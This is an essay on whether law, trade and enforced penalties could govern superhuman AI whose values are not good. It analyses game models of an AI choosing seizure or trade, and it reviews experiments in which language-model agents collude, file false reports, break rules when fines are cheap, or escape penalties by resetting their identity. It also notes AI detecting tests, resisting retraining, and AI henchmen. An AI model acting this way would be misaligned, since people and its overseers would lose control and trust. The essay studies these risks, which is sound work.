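The economist Robin Hanson hoped a rule of that kind would protect people from machines. His 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values* responded to a workshop where most of the experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought it mattered more that robots and people share a law they can all accept. He argued that if you had to emigrate, you would look for a country whose people wanted your skills, sold you good things cheaply and didn't rob you, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values.

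Hanson expected robots to become so capable that people would have few skills left to sell. We would then be like someone choosing a country to retire in, who mostly needs the locals to respect his property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with us through the same law they used among themselves, our savings could buy us a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

But robots would lack some of the reasons countries have to protect pensioners. Young people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, while robots wouldn't expect to become human. A country that robbed its foreign retirees would also stop attracting new ones, but robots wouldn't face this deterrent because humanity would retire only once.

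The condition that robots and humans share the same law is more promising. If one rule protects everyone's property, a robot that lets others rob humans weakens the rule that protects its own property. Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether robots could stop applying the rule to humans while keeping it for themselves.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who took up Hanson's argument, gave another reason to prefer law. We can't easily tell what values a much cleverer mind has, because we can't predict how it would act on any given values, but we can more easily check whether it has followed a simple rule. People already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some trouble, whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks was the best by everybody's values. This is a good reason for people to want machines to live under laws, but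 it doesn't give the machines a reason to obey them.

### Who would defend the weak?

Grace looked for such a reason in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* She had thought law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but she partly changed her mind.

An AI dealing with one person would gain by robbing him as soon as his property, less the cost of taking it, was worth more than anything he might produce. But under law, as Grace describes it, the AI also faces a very large group whose members have committed to defending the victims of smaller attacks. This enforcing coalition uses its combined power to uphold the law against anyone who breaks it. People might add almost nothing to its strength and still be safe, as long as most of the world's power stayed on the side of the law.

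Grace's first reason for thinking it would stay there is that plotting is dangerous. A plotter has to win over a majority, weighted by power, before anyone gives him away. Those he approaches have reason to expose him, because the coalition may punish them for keeping quiet.

A conspirator is less likely to be reported when fewer agents share power. Suppose each agent he approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him. If he is one of 101 equally powerful AI systems that hold nearly all the power, he has to win over 50 others for a majority, and the chance that none reports him is about 8 per cent. If only five systems hold it, he needs two others, and the chance is about 90 per cent.

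It may also be hard to count the agents. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies of an AI that have identical goals and can coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. A million such copies might therefore give people no more protection than one.

Her second reason is that those who rob one minority may belong to the next minority to be robbed. They would be left in a smaller group that had just robbed some of its members and got away with it. Suppose that humans own 5 per cent of all wealth and that the looters share it in proportion to what they already have. Each looter becomes about 5.3 per cent richer, so looting isn't worthwhile if it brings more than a 5 per cent chance of losing everything later. If humans owned only 0.1 per cent, any risk above one in a thousand would be enough to deter the looters. By this reasoning, people would be safer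 the less they owned.

But the looters have to believe that they might be next. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines when such fears can hold a group together. Suppose that three AI systems have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and that any group with more than half the total strength can take everything from the rest. The two strongest systems could rob the weakest, but then the strongest could rob its partner. The partner foresees this and refuses to join. The same is true of every other pair, because its weaker member would be the next victim. The three systems therefore leave one another alone, even without any good will.

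If humanity joins them with a strength of 1, the three systems can rob it together, and afterwards none of them will dare to rob another, as before. Since none of them has to fear being next, Grace's second reason does not protect people.

People do better if there are only two AI systems, with strengths of 4 and 5, and humanity has a strength of 2. If the two systems robbed humanity, the stronger one could then rob the weaker. So the weaker system will defend humanity, because their combined strength of 6 exceeds the stronger system's 5. But if humanity's strength fell below 1, their combined strength would be less than 5, and the stronger system could rob them both. Grace's second reason therefore works only when some of the strong would be less secure without the weak.

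Grace recognised part of this problem. She argued that if a clear line divided humans from machines, the machines might treat an attack on humans as a special case that wouldn't lead to other attacks. Such a line would also make secret plotting unnecessary. If each of the ten officials facing an illegal order expected the others to join a coup, they could all join without discussing it, and an obvious boundary could create the same expectation among machines. In experiments, players with higher intelligence scores cooperated less when they could see that their partners had lower scores, which gives some reason for concern.

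Grace therefore thought people would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them. She thought it would be a terrible idea to give humans and robots separate laws or legal systems. But no such arrangement would restrain a single agent stronger than all the others combined, because it would hold a majority of the power without needing allies.

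Grace also wondered how much of the law's present stability comes from compassion, which machines might lack. Most people wouldn't rob the elderly even if they could do it without risk, so their safety is weak evidence about how law would work among uncaring agents. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test. She thought they usually fare much better than they would without law, but she hadn't looked into it extensively.

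The Portuguese Inquisition is a less encouraging case. According to an account that Salib and Goldstein quote, it took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. This hurt other people too, because foreigners couldn't recover loans from imprisoned merchants and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. Grace's argument suggests that these wider losses should have discouraged the looting, but it went on. The looting was also legal. Grace counts a law that allows people to rob a minority as a breach of law in her sense, so her argument doesn't show that courts controlled by the strong would protect people.

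### Trading with a stronger partner

People might be safer if AI systems had something to gain from dealing with them. Hume thought that nobody would have any use for justice if each person could supply all their own needs, and that justice extends further as societies find advantages in dealing with one another. Salib and Goldstein want the law to create such advantages by giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They defend this as a way to keep humans safe, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

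Salib and Goldstein first consider what happens without these rights. An owner may lawfully shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from his own. The AI therefore has a reason to stop him, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs they assign are illustrative.

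| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 for each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 for each |

People and the AI face another prisoner's dilemma, so both will attack. Penalties can't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose this right raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the payoff of the humans exploiting it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI will then obey, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack gave the humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, which would leave the humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also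 doubt that people would keep respecting a right that lowered their payoff so much.

The two sides can't solve the problem by signing a peace treaty, because if one destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. But they can make enforceable contracts for ordinary goods and services. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and both sides would be better off. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

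This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would, in general, only increase the number of deals needed. But with enough discounting, no number of deals would be enough. If a gain from the next deal is worth δ times the same gain now, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ). For this to be more than 5,000,

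**3/(1 − δ) > 5,000, or δ > 0.9994**

With one deal a day, an AI could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. With one deal a year, the limit would be 0.06 per cent. The proposal therefore depends on frequent trade. Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of agreements.

It also depends on trust, because war is still an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too, and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the other will. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs 50 per cent confidence, and at 5,001 it needs 99.9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while people could still dominate them, to show that people intend to cooperate.

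Some evidence supports Kant's view that the spirit of trade works against war. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both studies could still hurt one another, so the findings don't show what trade would do for a group that had become almost harmless.

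### When is seizure worth more than trade?

Salib and Goldstein give an example of why even enemies may prefer a bargain to a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer to split the resources evenly.

The bargain gets worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning can expect 72 per cent from war and will accept nothing less. If the AI is certain to win, people can keep at most the 20 per cent that war would destroy, and if it could win while destroying only 1 per cent, they could keep at most 1 per cent.

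The prospect of future trade gives the AI another reason to avoid war. Suppose that people own property worth 1,000 to an AI, which also owns 1,000 itself and will lose it all if it attacks and fails. If it is s times as strong as they are, its chance of winning is s/(s + 1). Fighting costs it 400 when the two sides are equal, and proportionally less as it gets stronger. The value of seizure, less its costs and risks, is

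**1,000 × (s − 1)/(s + 1) − 400/s**

Suppose also that trade with people brings the AI 15 a year. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, all of this trade is worth about 300 to it today.

| Strength of the AI compared with humans | Chance of winning | Value of seizure | Better choice if trade is worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | −400 | Trade |
| 2 times | 67% | 133 | Trade |
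| 3 times | 75% | 367 | Seizure |
| 10 times | 91% | 778 | Seizure |
| 100 times | 99% | 976 | Seizure |

The AI will switch from trade to seizure when it is just over 2.5 times as strong as people. But seizure can never be worth more than the 1,000 that people own. If trade brought the AI 50 a year, that whole stream of income would be worth about 1,000, and the AI would prefer trade no matter how strong it became.

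Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people might become more valuable as AI systems improve, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing her taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers and save its own capacity for more valuable work.

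This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, people can do the maintenance without using any. If it is short of energy, and a person needs more energy to live than a robot needs to do the same work, having the person do it leaves the AI with less energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

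Even when people have a comparative advantage, they may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, but most were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

A stronger AI might also be able to take people's property and still get their work. In Salib and Goldstein's final game, an attack ends all dealings between the two sides. But a conqueror usually wants his subjects alive so that he can tax them, and Hume's weak creatures would have had to obey as well as give up their possessions. An AI that could force people to maintain its computers would benefit from their comparative advantage without paying them, so their usefulness might keep them alive without keeping them free.

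Seizing property may also become more valuable. A more capable AI could probably do more with the same land and energy, so people's property might be worth 5,000 to it instead of 1,000. Trade would have to gain value at least as fast to remain the better choice.

The AI's growing strength can lead to conflict long before it makes an attack worthwhile for the AI. If people expect the AI to become strong enough to seize everything in ten years, they have a reason to attack it now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Political scientists call this danger the Thucydides trap, and Salib and Goldstein discuss it as a problem for rights that only transfer benefits from humans to AI systems. They think trade avoids the danger because both sides gain, but that holds only if people expect trade to stay more valuable to the AI than seizing everything.

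Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no incentive to cooperate, because it could win a war while losing almost nothing and would have no use for human work. To keep AI systems from becoming that powerful, they would withhold the rights to reproduce, improve themselves and keep their activities private. The rights they do grant would come with duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so penalties could start to deter it.

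They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. In our example, the AI would prefer trade, however strong it was, if people could reliably destroy 700 of the 1,000 before it took their property. But the AI would have a good reason to disable the system first.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving AIs rights is more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, because without rights humans and AIs would almost certainly fight. They base that prediction on their first game, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation better. If an AI would have stayed peaceful anyway, rights might do little except help it grow richer and more powerful.

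The example also leaves out other AI systems. If they would impose a penalty of 700 on any AI that robbed people, seizure would never be worth more than trade. A strong enough coalition could therefore protect people even if trade with them was worth very little, but its members would need a reason to impose the penalty.

### Would abler agents need law at all?

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao argued in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, that AI systems might have less reason than people to keep a common law. According to Chiao, governing by law is valuable because general rules help people work around their limits. People can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value the rule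 of law, and advanced AI might also let people manage with fewer general rules.

For example, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is too low for a good driver on an empty road and too high in thick fog, but people use it because nobody can work out a safe speed for every car at every moment. AI systems that could do this, and that trusted one another's calculations, might not need the limit.

But people also need law because they want the same things. Two AI systems could know exactly how much energy a power station produces and each still want all of it. Greater intelligence might help them reach a bargain, but they would still need some way to make each other keep it. Chiao's argument is therefore stronger for rules that make up for ignorance or bias than for rules that protect agents from one another.

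Hanson and Grace still face a difficulty, because humans would benefit from general rules being crude. A simple rule against theft covers human property without anyone having to decide whether humans deserve the protection. AI systems able to judge each case separately could agree on a more precise rule that protected all their own property and no human property.

Grace's second reason also depends partly on ignorance. A looter fears that he may be next because he can't be sure where the looting will stop. AI systems that could predict one another well enough might know that it would stop with humans, as it did with the three systems of strengths 3, 4 and 5. But if they foresaw that it would continue, those that expected to be next would have a selfish reason to protect people.

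## Could institutions govern superhuman AI that lacks good values?

Several researchers now propose to govern AI agents much as Kant proposed to govern devils, with rules that make agents behave well whatever their values. Some have tested such rules on groups of language models, but these tests can only show what works on agents weaker than superhuman AI.

### Seven principles for a society of agents

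Törnberg argues that training each AI agent well won't be enough, because how a group of agents behaves also depends on the rules they work under. The essay draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science carried out by AI agents.

| Principle | What it could mean for a journal run by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other people's |
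| Accountable authority | Editors must perform well to keep their powers, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Judging whether a finding is sound is a separate task from judging how much attention it deserves |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers use different models and record their views before they see anyone else's |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and revises its record when a finding fails |
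| Human direction | People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning | People compare rules by experiment and change those that fail |

Most of these principles would also suit a nation of devils. The first discourages free-riding, for example, and the fourth guards against inspectors who all miss the same breaches. But human direction has no counterpart in Kant's problem, because nobody outside the nation sets its goals. It is also the hardest to enforce on superhuman AI, since agents more capable than people would need some reason to accept human authority.

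Törnberg warns that rules made for humans may not work for AI agents. Human institutions often rely on people keeping one identity and caring about their reputation, but operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. Agents may also respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Törnberg therefore treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them on groups of agents with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One group might have to review papers before submitting any, while another could choose whether to review. Researchers could plant errors in the manuscripts and count how many each group found.

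Institutions would also have to check separately whether each group of agents kept to the goals people had set. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together very effectively on something they had no permission to do.

Kant's designer could never have run such an experiment, because no two nations differ only in their constitutions. Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that follows five of the principles, but the essay presents it as an illustration and reports no results.

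### The state as a superhuman agent

A more optimistic argument starts from the fact that people already live with states, which are more powerful than any individual. In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Elsner (2025) points out that states combine many different minds to achieve superhuman goals. Elsner thinks a practical superintelligence would probably also consist of many agents, so we can learn about it from the history of states instead of working everything out from first principles.

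States and AI systems share some problems. Officials may serve themselves instead of the people they work for, just as an AI agent may pursue something other than its task. States with very different aims all seek money and weapons, because these help with almost any aim. Many AI researchers expect advanced AI to seek power for the same reason. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* looks for remedies in checks and balances and in Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy. In both, the preferences of a state's members limit what the state can do.

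These limits work because a state's soldiers and clerks are people who have families among the citizens and can refuse an order. If AI agents did their jobs, human preferences would not limit the state unless the agents had some reason to respect those preferences. Elsner sees part of this danger, and warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers involved in a state's actions.

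### Written rules and enforced rules

Basu said that a law by itself is only ink on paper, and *Institutional AI* tested a similar idea on language models. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly decided how much to produce of two goods whose prices fell as output rose. They could collude by each leaving one good to the other. In the first version of the experiment, they were free to do so. In the second, their instructions included a written constitution that forbade collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public figures on output and market share and punished signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profit, and could then suspend the firm. Each version ran 90 times.

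| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties worked for all six combinations of models. The reasoning behind them is the same as in Becker's formula, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain. The program warned or punished someone in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, so the firms did not simply foresee the penalties and behave.

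This is good evidence that enforcement can change what AI agents do when a written rule does not. It is less clear how much the firms competed. The program looked for collusion in much the same figures that the researchers used to score the results, so a firm could have learned to avoid the warning signs. The fall in profit suggests more competition, but the fines themselves caused part of that fall. The enforcer was a simple program that had no goals of its own and that the firms could not bribe, so the experiment did not test the problem of the guardians.

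Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had AI agents help enforce the rules. The agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Half were bad agents. Some had become bad through training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the game, and others were instructed to win at all costs.

At first, any report removed the accused agent immediately. Bad agents used this to get rid of honest competitors. When the bad agents were ones trained on bad data, good agents disappeared from the marketing and chatbot games nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, however, the same kind of bad agent mostly made accurate reports. It had a selfish reason to report real offenders, because their overfishing reduced the stock that every agent depended on. This is very close to what Kant hoped for from conflicting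 private intentions, but it failed in the games where a rival's offence didn't hurt the agent reporting it and removing any rival was equally useful.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing agents who made false reports, which resembles Polinsky and Shavell's advice to punish false accusers as heavily as possible. This rule worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But honest agents also make mistakes, and in one chatbot game the rule did worse than removing agents at random.

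The most reliable method gave each agent a score for its past reports. An agent with *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones has a score of

**(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))**

where *k* sets how severely false reports count. A new agent starts at two thirds, and the system checks an accusation only when the combined scores of the accusers reach that level. If *k* is 3, one false report halves the agent's score to a third, and it needs six accurate reports to recover. A second false report would cut the score to a sixth. The system therefore forgives an occasional mistake but soon stops listening to a habitual liar. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

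But half the agents in every group were honest, and a separate model outside the competition checked the reports, two advantages that a nation of devils would lack.

Penalties can also backfire, as in the Haifa day-care centres. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy printer toner for a company under a state rule that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash now obeyed only 34 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 only 48 per cent, though five models still always obeyed. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini again obeyed every time.

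Gemini responded to the fines as we would expect a devil to, since a devil would break the rule when the expected fine was less than the saving. But a devil who expected no penalty would also have bought the cheap toner, and Gemini did not. Perhaps the fine made a duty seem like something a company could pay to ignore. Or perhaps the models assumed that an unstated penalty would be severe, a selfish explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini considered for the parents. News of enforcement could also increase compliance. Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed a more neutrally worded rule 8 per cent of the time when fines were small and unlikely, but 92 per cent once it was told that another company had been fined.

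AI agents may not choose to set up penalties for themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents wrote through discussion with rules that an outside program found by trial and error. In a public goods game, the program's rule was that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. One group of agents instead wrote a minimum contribution into its constitution and declared that shortfalls would be corrected "automatically", although nothing in the simulation could correct them. If agents generally avoid writing penalties for their own members, an outside lawgiver like Clohesy's would have to supply them.

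### Whom would a court punish?

An AI agent might be able to take on a new identity after a crime, which a devil can't do. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation may fail to discipline an agent when whoever controls it can cheaply replace its identity. In an earlier example, a merchant could gain 100 from a breach but stood to lose 500 in penalties and 300 in future trade if caught. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, his expected loss was 320, so he obeyed. Suppose an AI merchant can escape both losses by starting again under a new identity, which costs 50. Its expected loss is then 20, and it would break the law even if it were certain to be caught, because 50 is still less than the gain of 100.

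A state could require agents to pay a deposit before they trade. At the same rate of detection, any deposit above 200 would deter this merchant, because getting caught would cost it the deposit as well as the 50. But deposits also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford them.

Copying makes it harder to decide who is responsible. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes three ways an institution could treat a copy of an agent: as a new supplier with its own duties and income, as a temporary worker that has no account and disappears after doing a task for the original owner, or as a successor that takes over the original's standing commitment but not its money. The choice affects punishment, because a court can't usefully fine a worker that no longer exists, and a successor that inherits a commitment without any money may be unable to pay for breaking it.

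*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that incentives will fail unless the law identifies agents in a way that matches their goals. If a thousand copies pursue one goal and a court shuts down the copy that broke the law, the other 999 can keep pursuing it. Holding all thousand responsible might deter them, but it would be unjust and pointless if the copies had developed different goals.

Törnberg proposes holding a human or an organisation responsible for each agent and keeping records of what the agent does. This gives the court someone with a fixed identity and money to lose. But fining the operator will restrain the agent only if the operator can control it or the agent cares what happens to the operator, and both are in doubt for a superhuman AI without good values.

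It is also unclear whether today's agents have interests that a penalty could harm. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. A language model playing a game may try to earn tokens because it was instructed to, and stop valuing them when the game ends.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models play a game like Fehr and Gächter's. The chance to punish one another had made people contribute far more, but it slightly lowered final-round contributions from models of every size. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed for points by choosing what to post. They chose harmful content 63 per cent of the time after the platform had removed one of their posts, compared with 35 per cent after a round without a removal. The removals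 may not have caused the difference, because agents that often post harmful content also have more posts removed. Nine of the ten agents in a tournament would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so they were also failing to serve their own interests.

Institutions can limit harm from agents that don't respond to penalties. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) distinguishes deterrence from containment. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks can't learn from a punishment, but an institution can slow it down or ban it. Containment works even if the agent understands nothing, as long as the institution can keep it out, which would be much harder with a superhuman agent.

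### Makers who can inspect and retrain

Kant's designer had to accept the devils as they were, but AI developers can change a model. They can test it with thousands of simulated temptations, study its internal workings, and retrain it if they don't like what they find. They can then give every copy the same correction.

We learn less from testing a self-interested agent than from testing an honest one. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave less than 0.3 per cent of the time in situations like the tests. But a devil who could recognise a test would pass all 1,000 and then behave differently outside them. *Institutional AI* cites research showing that models can change their behaviour when they infer that they are being tested. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings would help, but current methods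 can't reliably reveal everything it might do.

Unlike punishment, retraining can change what an agent wants. A fine only makes it more expensive for a devil to act on its wish for an exemption, while successful retraining would remove the wish. If developers could do this reliably, they wouldn't need a constitution for devils. If retraining works only some of the time, it may instead teach a model to hide the behaviour developers were trying to remove. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI that wants to keep its present goals would also have a reason to resist retraining.

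### Training systems to obey the law

Some legal scholars would use this power over AI systems to make them disposed to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts law-following AI agents with "AI henchmen". Both are loyal to the person they work for, but a law-following agent refuses to break important laws for that person, while a henchman breaks them whenever it expects this to serve that person's interests.

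A henchman would often behave well. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit because he doesn't want the police to stop him. The henchman has the same attitude to the law as Kant's devils, except that it calculates on someone else's behalf. Gemini was acting rather like a henchman when it bought the uncertified toner, since the company would have paid the fine.

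O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people obey the law partly because of penalties and partly because they respect it. An AI agent without that respect may be more willing than a person to break the law. They therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and to require developers to build agents that obey. In government and other high-stakes areas, anyone who wants to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law. They think obedience to core parts of criminal and constitutional law matters most, and they don't ask for perfect obedience to every law.

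This proposal gives up Kant's premise, because O'Keefe and colleagues would avoid creating beings with no respect for law. They call it a form of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably keep to human goals and constraints. The proposal requires less than full moral goodness, because an agent could respect the law without caring about anyone. But Kant's solution was appealing because it didn't depend on anyone's inner disposition, and here developers would have to produce a disposition to respect the law and confirm that they had succeeded.

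A disposition to obey the law could also fail where the law has gaps. An agent that followed only the law's wording could still sell wine diluted with cider if that wording didn't forbid it. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, wants AI systems to learn more from the law than a list of prohibitions. Earlier writers mostly treated law as a way to identify violations, but Boeglin thinks it can also guide AI systems in how to act.

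Suppose you ask an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a weekend when a famous race has pushed the price to $1,000. Under the law of agency, the assistant works for you and not for a company that offers its developer a commission. The rules for interpreting contracts help it work out whether you meant to pay that much. Criminal law forbids it from blackmailing the hotel into a discount. An agent that had absorbed the reasons behind these rules should cope better with cases nobody foresaw, though a system trained on bad laws might follow those very well too. Boeglin recognises that the law is sometimes flawed or incomplete, that following it can be burdensome, and that people wrote it for people.

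Current models give mixed evidence about how reliable such a disposition would be. In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues mainly compared four combinations of wording and fine. Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the rule every time under all four, including one in which it was told the rule wasn't mandatory. They compare such models to people who obey a law because they accept its authority. But the certified suppliers took a week or more to deliver, while the others took two or three days, and when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model obeyed a neutrally worded rule with a small fine more than 9 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow every law whatever the user said brought Qwen back to 100 per cent, but DeepSeek, MiniMax and Gemma stayed at zero.

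### AI systems as guardians

If developers could give some AI systems lasting good values, those systems might enforce the law on the others. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they don't claim that anyone will build such institutions.

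Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI institution could store an exact record of its original values in many places and correct any errors in it. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would not have had time to change. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them debate the answer. If individual systems drifted in random directions, a majority vote would cancel most of the drift. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with uncontested economic and military power could also protect itself from almost any rival on Earth.

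Such a guardian would solve the problem of the guardians, because it would not want to exempt itself and so would need no guardian above it. It would also remove Kant's worry about good emperors with bad heirs, because an AI guardian would never need a successor. But this solution requires at least one reliable member of the state, and a nation of devils has none. It also requires AI alignment, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to achieve.

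The same methods could preserve a bad ruler's values. People close to Domitian and Commodus killed them, and later tyrants have also had to worry about their own guards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. A ruler with AI guards would not have to worry about human guards turning on him.

In the example of the ten officials, an illegal order succeeds if at least six carry it out. A ruler who replaced six of them with AI henchmen would no longer need to persuade anyone. If five of the ten were law-following AI systems instead, the order would always fail. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. But law-following AI would not protect anyone from a ruler who could change the law first.

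It also matters whether the AI officials share the same flaws. Suppose training has a 90 per cent chance of producing a system that refuses illegal orders. If all ten officials are copies of one system, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will obey a ruler's illegal orders. If ten developers train them separately and their failures are independent, the chance that at least six will obey is only about one in 7,000. Shared flaws could also make copies poor rivals, although *Institutional AI* found that pairs of the same model colluded no more than pairs of different models. Majority voting can't correct a flaw that all the voters share.

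### Institutions, values or both?

The best argument for relying on institutions is that they don't require anyone to know an AI system's goals, which was also one of Grace's reasons for preferring law. A government can't retrain every model that companies and other countries build, but it can impose the same deposits, records and penalties on all of them. The general framework in *Institutional AI* proposes to govern AI agents by explicit, verifiable mechanisms alone, without the moral commitment and concern for reputation that human institutions also draw on. The paper's market experiment shows that such mechanisms can work on agents that ignore a written ban. Researchers can also run the same agents under a hundred different constitutions before choosing one.

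However, every successful enforcer in these experiments stood outside the group and had complete power over it. The researchers' program could take all of a firm's profit, and the firm had no way to act against it. People would not have this advantage over superhuman AI. The agents could look for flaws in the enforcer as well as in the rules, and if one of them became stronger than the whole enforcing coalition, penalties would no longer deter it.

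As with devils, enforcement would have to be close to perfect against attempts to seize power, and AI systems might have far more opportunities to try. If they had a million opportunities a year, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent. Trial and error would be a poor way to improve the rules, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. A constitution that had worked on a hundred groups of weaker agents might still fail with a more capable group.

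Many researchers therefore want both good values and good institutions. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI as a complement to holding people liable for what their agents do, and Törnberg thinks we need aligned agents as well as good institutions. Good values would restrain an agent when nobody could detect its wrongdoing, as with the purse on the empty road, and institutions would catch some of the agents whose training had failed. If bad values got past training 10 per cent of the time, and institutions failed to stop 10 per cent of those agents, only 1 per cent of all agents would do serious harm. But the two failures may not be independent, because an agent clever enough to hide its values in training would also be harder for an institution to catch.

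Values and institutions also affect each other. Honest agents make enforcement easier because they report offences accurately and refuse to join a coup. Badly chosen penalties might make agents less willing to obey, as the small fine seems to have done with Gemini. Researchers could measure how much honesty an institution needs by repeating Ye and Steinhardt's experiment with fewer good agents, from half the population down to none. A population with no good agents would be a small version of Kant's nation of devils, provided that bad agents also did the checking.
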